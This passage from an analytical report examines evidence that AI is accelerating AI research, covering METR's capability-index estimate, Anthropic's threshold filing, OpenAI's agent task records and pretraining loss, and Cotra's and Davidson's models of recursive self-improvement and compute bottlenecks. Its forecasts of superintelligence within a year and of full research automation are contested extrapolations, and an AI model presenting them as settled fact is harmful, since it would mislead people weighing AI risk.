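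On an invented benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model at 150 on the index would score 73% and one at 160 would score 88%, so the benchmark separates them well. On an easier benchmark with D = 100 and the same a, the two models would score 99.3% and 99.8%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. This is why METR lists the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among the weaknesses of its estimate.

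Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own scale had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 scores 136.6 on this scale, and its o3 from April 2025 scores 147.1.

In a reanalysis in *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend on Anthropic's index at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 15 points a year. But dprkay found that the data fit nearly as well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new class of larger models, and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

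If the old pace was 15 points a year, a steady pace 1.9 times as fast would add 28.5 points in a year. A pace 1.63 times as fast would add about 24.5, and a one-off jump of 4 points would bring the total to about 28.5 as well. The totals would differ in the second year because the jump doesn't recur.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. Using only public models makes it easier to argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same.

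### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are redacted.

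The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, so AI's effect is smaller than a doubling. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and other causes added 0.18. Without AI's help, the pace today would be 1.18, so AI would be making progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18).

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's thread of short posts, offers a rival explanation. Progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in pace in the second half of 2024. nostalgebraist traces this to OpenAI, whose models began improving faster when it started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models kept improving at their earlier pace until late 2025, when that pace also roughly doubled. Since each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, the later speed-up may come from Anthropic making the same improvement in training a year after OpenAI. Nobody credited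 coding agents with the first speed-up. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models seemed to drive the acceleration in three of the four capability measures it studied.

METR partly agrees, accepting that other factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the fast pace has lasted. OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its own speed-up, so a new training method can raise the pace for a long time without help from agents. If agents are the main cause, the pace should keep rising as they improve. One year of public scores is too little to show whether it does.

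Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in its securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended filing of 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Anthropic therefore relied on the word "expect" in its own rule, and the filing does not show whether progress had already doubled.

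### OpenAI's records of agents at work

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It also reported that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

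A second *Research acceleration* (2026) post, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. It estimates how often agents complete a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
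| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing the code that serves finished models to users | – | 25% |

These tasks came from researchers' daily work, so they are more relevant to a laboratory's pace than benchmark tasks are. But the researchers chose what to delegate, and they may now delegate different tasks than they did in March. The task lengths are also estimates of human effort. In the September figures, another AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases.

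OpenAI does not use any of this to estimate how much research as a whole has sped up. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they do badly take up more of the researchers' time and limit how fast research moves.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

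In November, OpenAI also published the losses of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. It measured them all on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of training. The results are in log-perplexity, the same kind of measure as the loss in the nanoGPT speedrun.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, the average probability of the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in five or six months as it did in the roughly three years before the change. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown.

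The new trend covers less than a year and doesn't show what caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes an explanation that doesn't depend on agents' help. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If OpenAI fixed its scaling problems then, it could have applied two years of human ideas at once and quickly trained several larger models afterward. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but argues that any other explanation has to be better than this one.

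A fall in loss also doesn't translate directly into better research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who published the company's loss record on 4 December, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. The capability indexes show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

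Laboratories may also come to base decisions on loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that they set limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but lists three drawbacks of using loss to set limits.

### Why a laboratory can speed up when agents fail alone

METR's estimate seems hard to reconcile with InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations, in which agents working alone made little or no progress on research questions. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Four differences between tests and laboratories could explain the contrast, and the evidence for them varies.

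The best-supported claim is that people direct the agents. Agents at OpenAI do very little high-level planning, and people choose the priorities and judge the results. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In an essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic describes a similar division of labour, in which Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. In the shadow evaluations, the agents worked without human direction and dropped promising ideas too early.

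Research also involves a lot of engineering. In January, OpenAI's researchers used agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code, and they have since made more use of them for technical help and for monitoring runs. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. The agents in the shadow evaluations also did this kind of work well, even though the papers they wrote failed. However, agents succeeded only 25% of the time on serving code, so they are far from reliable at every kind of engineering.

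The evidence on spending is less clear. The agents in the shadow evaluations had about $500 a day for the language model, less than the median OpenAI researcher was using in August. A heavy user at $7,000 a day would spend 14 times as much. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers now use up to $23,000 a day. But the two main agents left more than half of their money unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have saved their papers.

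Laboratories also have better models than outsiders can test. In dprkay's reading of METR's chart, two internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Another internal model scored well above the earlier ones. Nobody has published a test of internal models on independent discovery, so the evidence doesn't show whether they would do better at it.

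METR's index covers well-specified tasks, and progress on those can double without progress on choosing research questions doubling too.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, Cotra argues, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two. Her argument separates the growth of AI capability into growth in training computation, c, and growth in the efficiency of training methods, s. Suppose total growth becomes r times as fast while computation grows as before. Then efficiency has to grow

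x = r + (r − 1) × c/s

times as fast. With r = 2, x is 3 if the two sources were equally important at first and 2.5 if efficiency was growing twice as fast as computation. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If computing power stayed the same, raising effort by 2 to 3 times would require 4 to 9 times as much labour. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner at a faster pace. Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that after several months at the higher pace the necessary increase in labour would be around 10 times, equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work in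 a day.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the true speed-up is METR's 1.4 for all developers, x falls to between 1.6 and 1.8, and the initial increase in labour falls to about threefold. If labour has a weight of 0.3 in research effort instead of 0.5, an x of 2.5 would require about 21 times as much labour instead of 6.

Cotra's estimate is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the weaknesses of self-reports apply here too. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as compact as the old, all the economic models Kwa tried imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion, which would not hold if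 agents write longer or less useful code.

Cotra then extends the trend. Better models should speed researchers up more, which should improve the models faster still. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. The extrapolation assumes that each round of improvement produces a larger one, but as the arithmetic of compounding showed, the gain from one round is little evidence that the next will be larger.

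### Three links and where they could fail

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies AI-driven growth, divides the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply for each. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. With computing power held fixed, the loop speeds up only if the links together are strong enough for each gain to produce a larger one.

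Davidson now considers the first link much stronger, because a moderate rise on the capability index seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour. The third link looks a little stronger, since some recent progress came from improvements that were easier to find than expected, such as those in reinforcement learning. Doubting that agents caused the speed-up is a reason to raise the estimate of this link further, because the speed-up must then have had another cause.

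Limits from computing power would appear at the second link. More researchers, human or artificial, may have to wait for the same chips. Some economists expect this to stop progress almost at once, and Davidson thinks that a doubling caused by extra labour rules out their view. Even with such a doubling, a limit could still take effect later.

A simple model shows why. METR describes a paper by two of its researchers and seven other economists, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that works through several models of how AI may speed up AI research. One standard way to represent a bottleneck is

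effort = (½ × L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

where L is labour as a multiple of its old level, computing power stays at 1, and a more negative ρ means a tighter bottleneck. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root that Cotra uses.

| Labour compared with before | No fixed limit (Cotra's assumption) | Looser bottleneck (ρ = −0.5) | Tighter bottleneck (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
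| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 4.0 | 2.0 |

If extra labour really has made training efficiency grow 2.5 times as fast as before, the tighter bottleneck is ruled out, because it allows at most a factor of 2. The looser one is still possible, and would cap research effort at four times its old level. If the true factor is only 1.6 to 1.8, both bottlenecks are possible. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

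Davidson also worries that some methods may work, or show their value, only in very large training runs. If much progress depends on such methods, laboratories will need larger runs to find them, which require more chips and take months, however many agents they have to run small experiments. The speedrun's model is far too small to test these methods, so even a perfect result would provide no evidence about them.

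Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.
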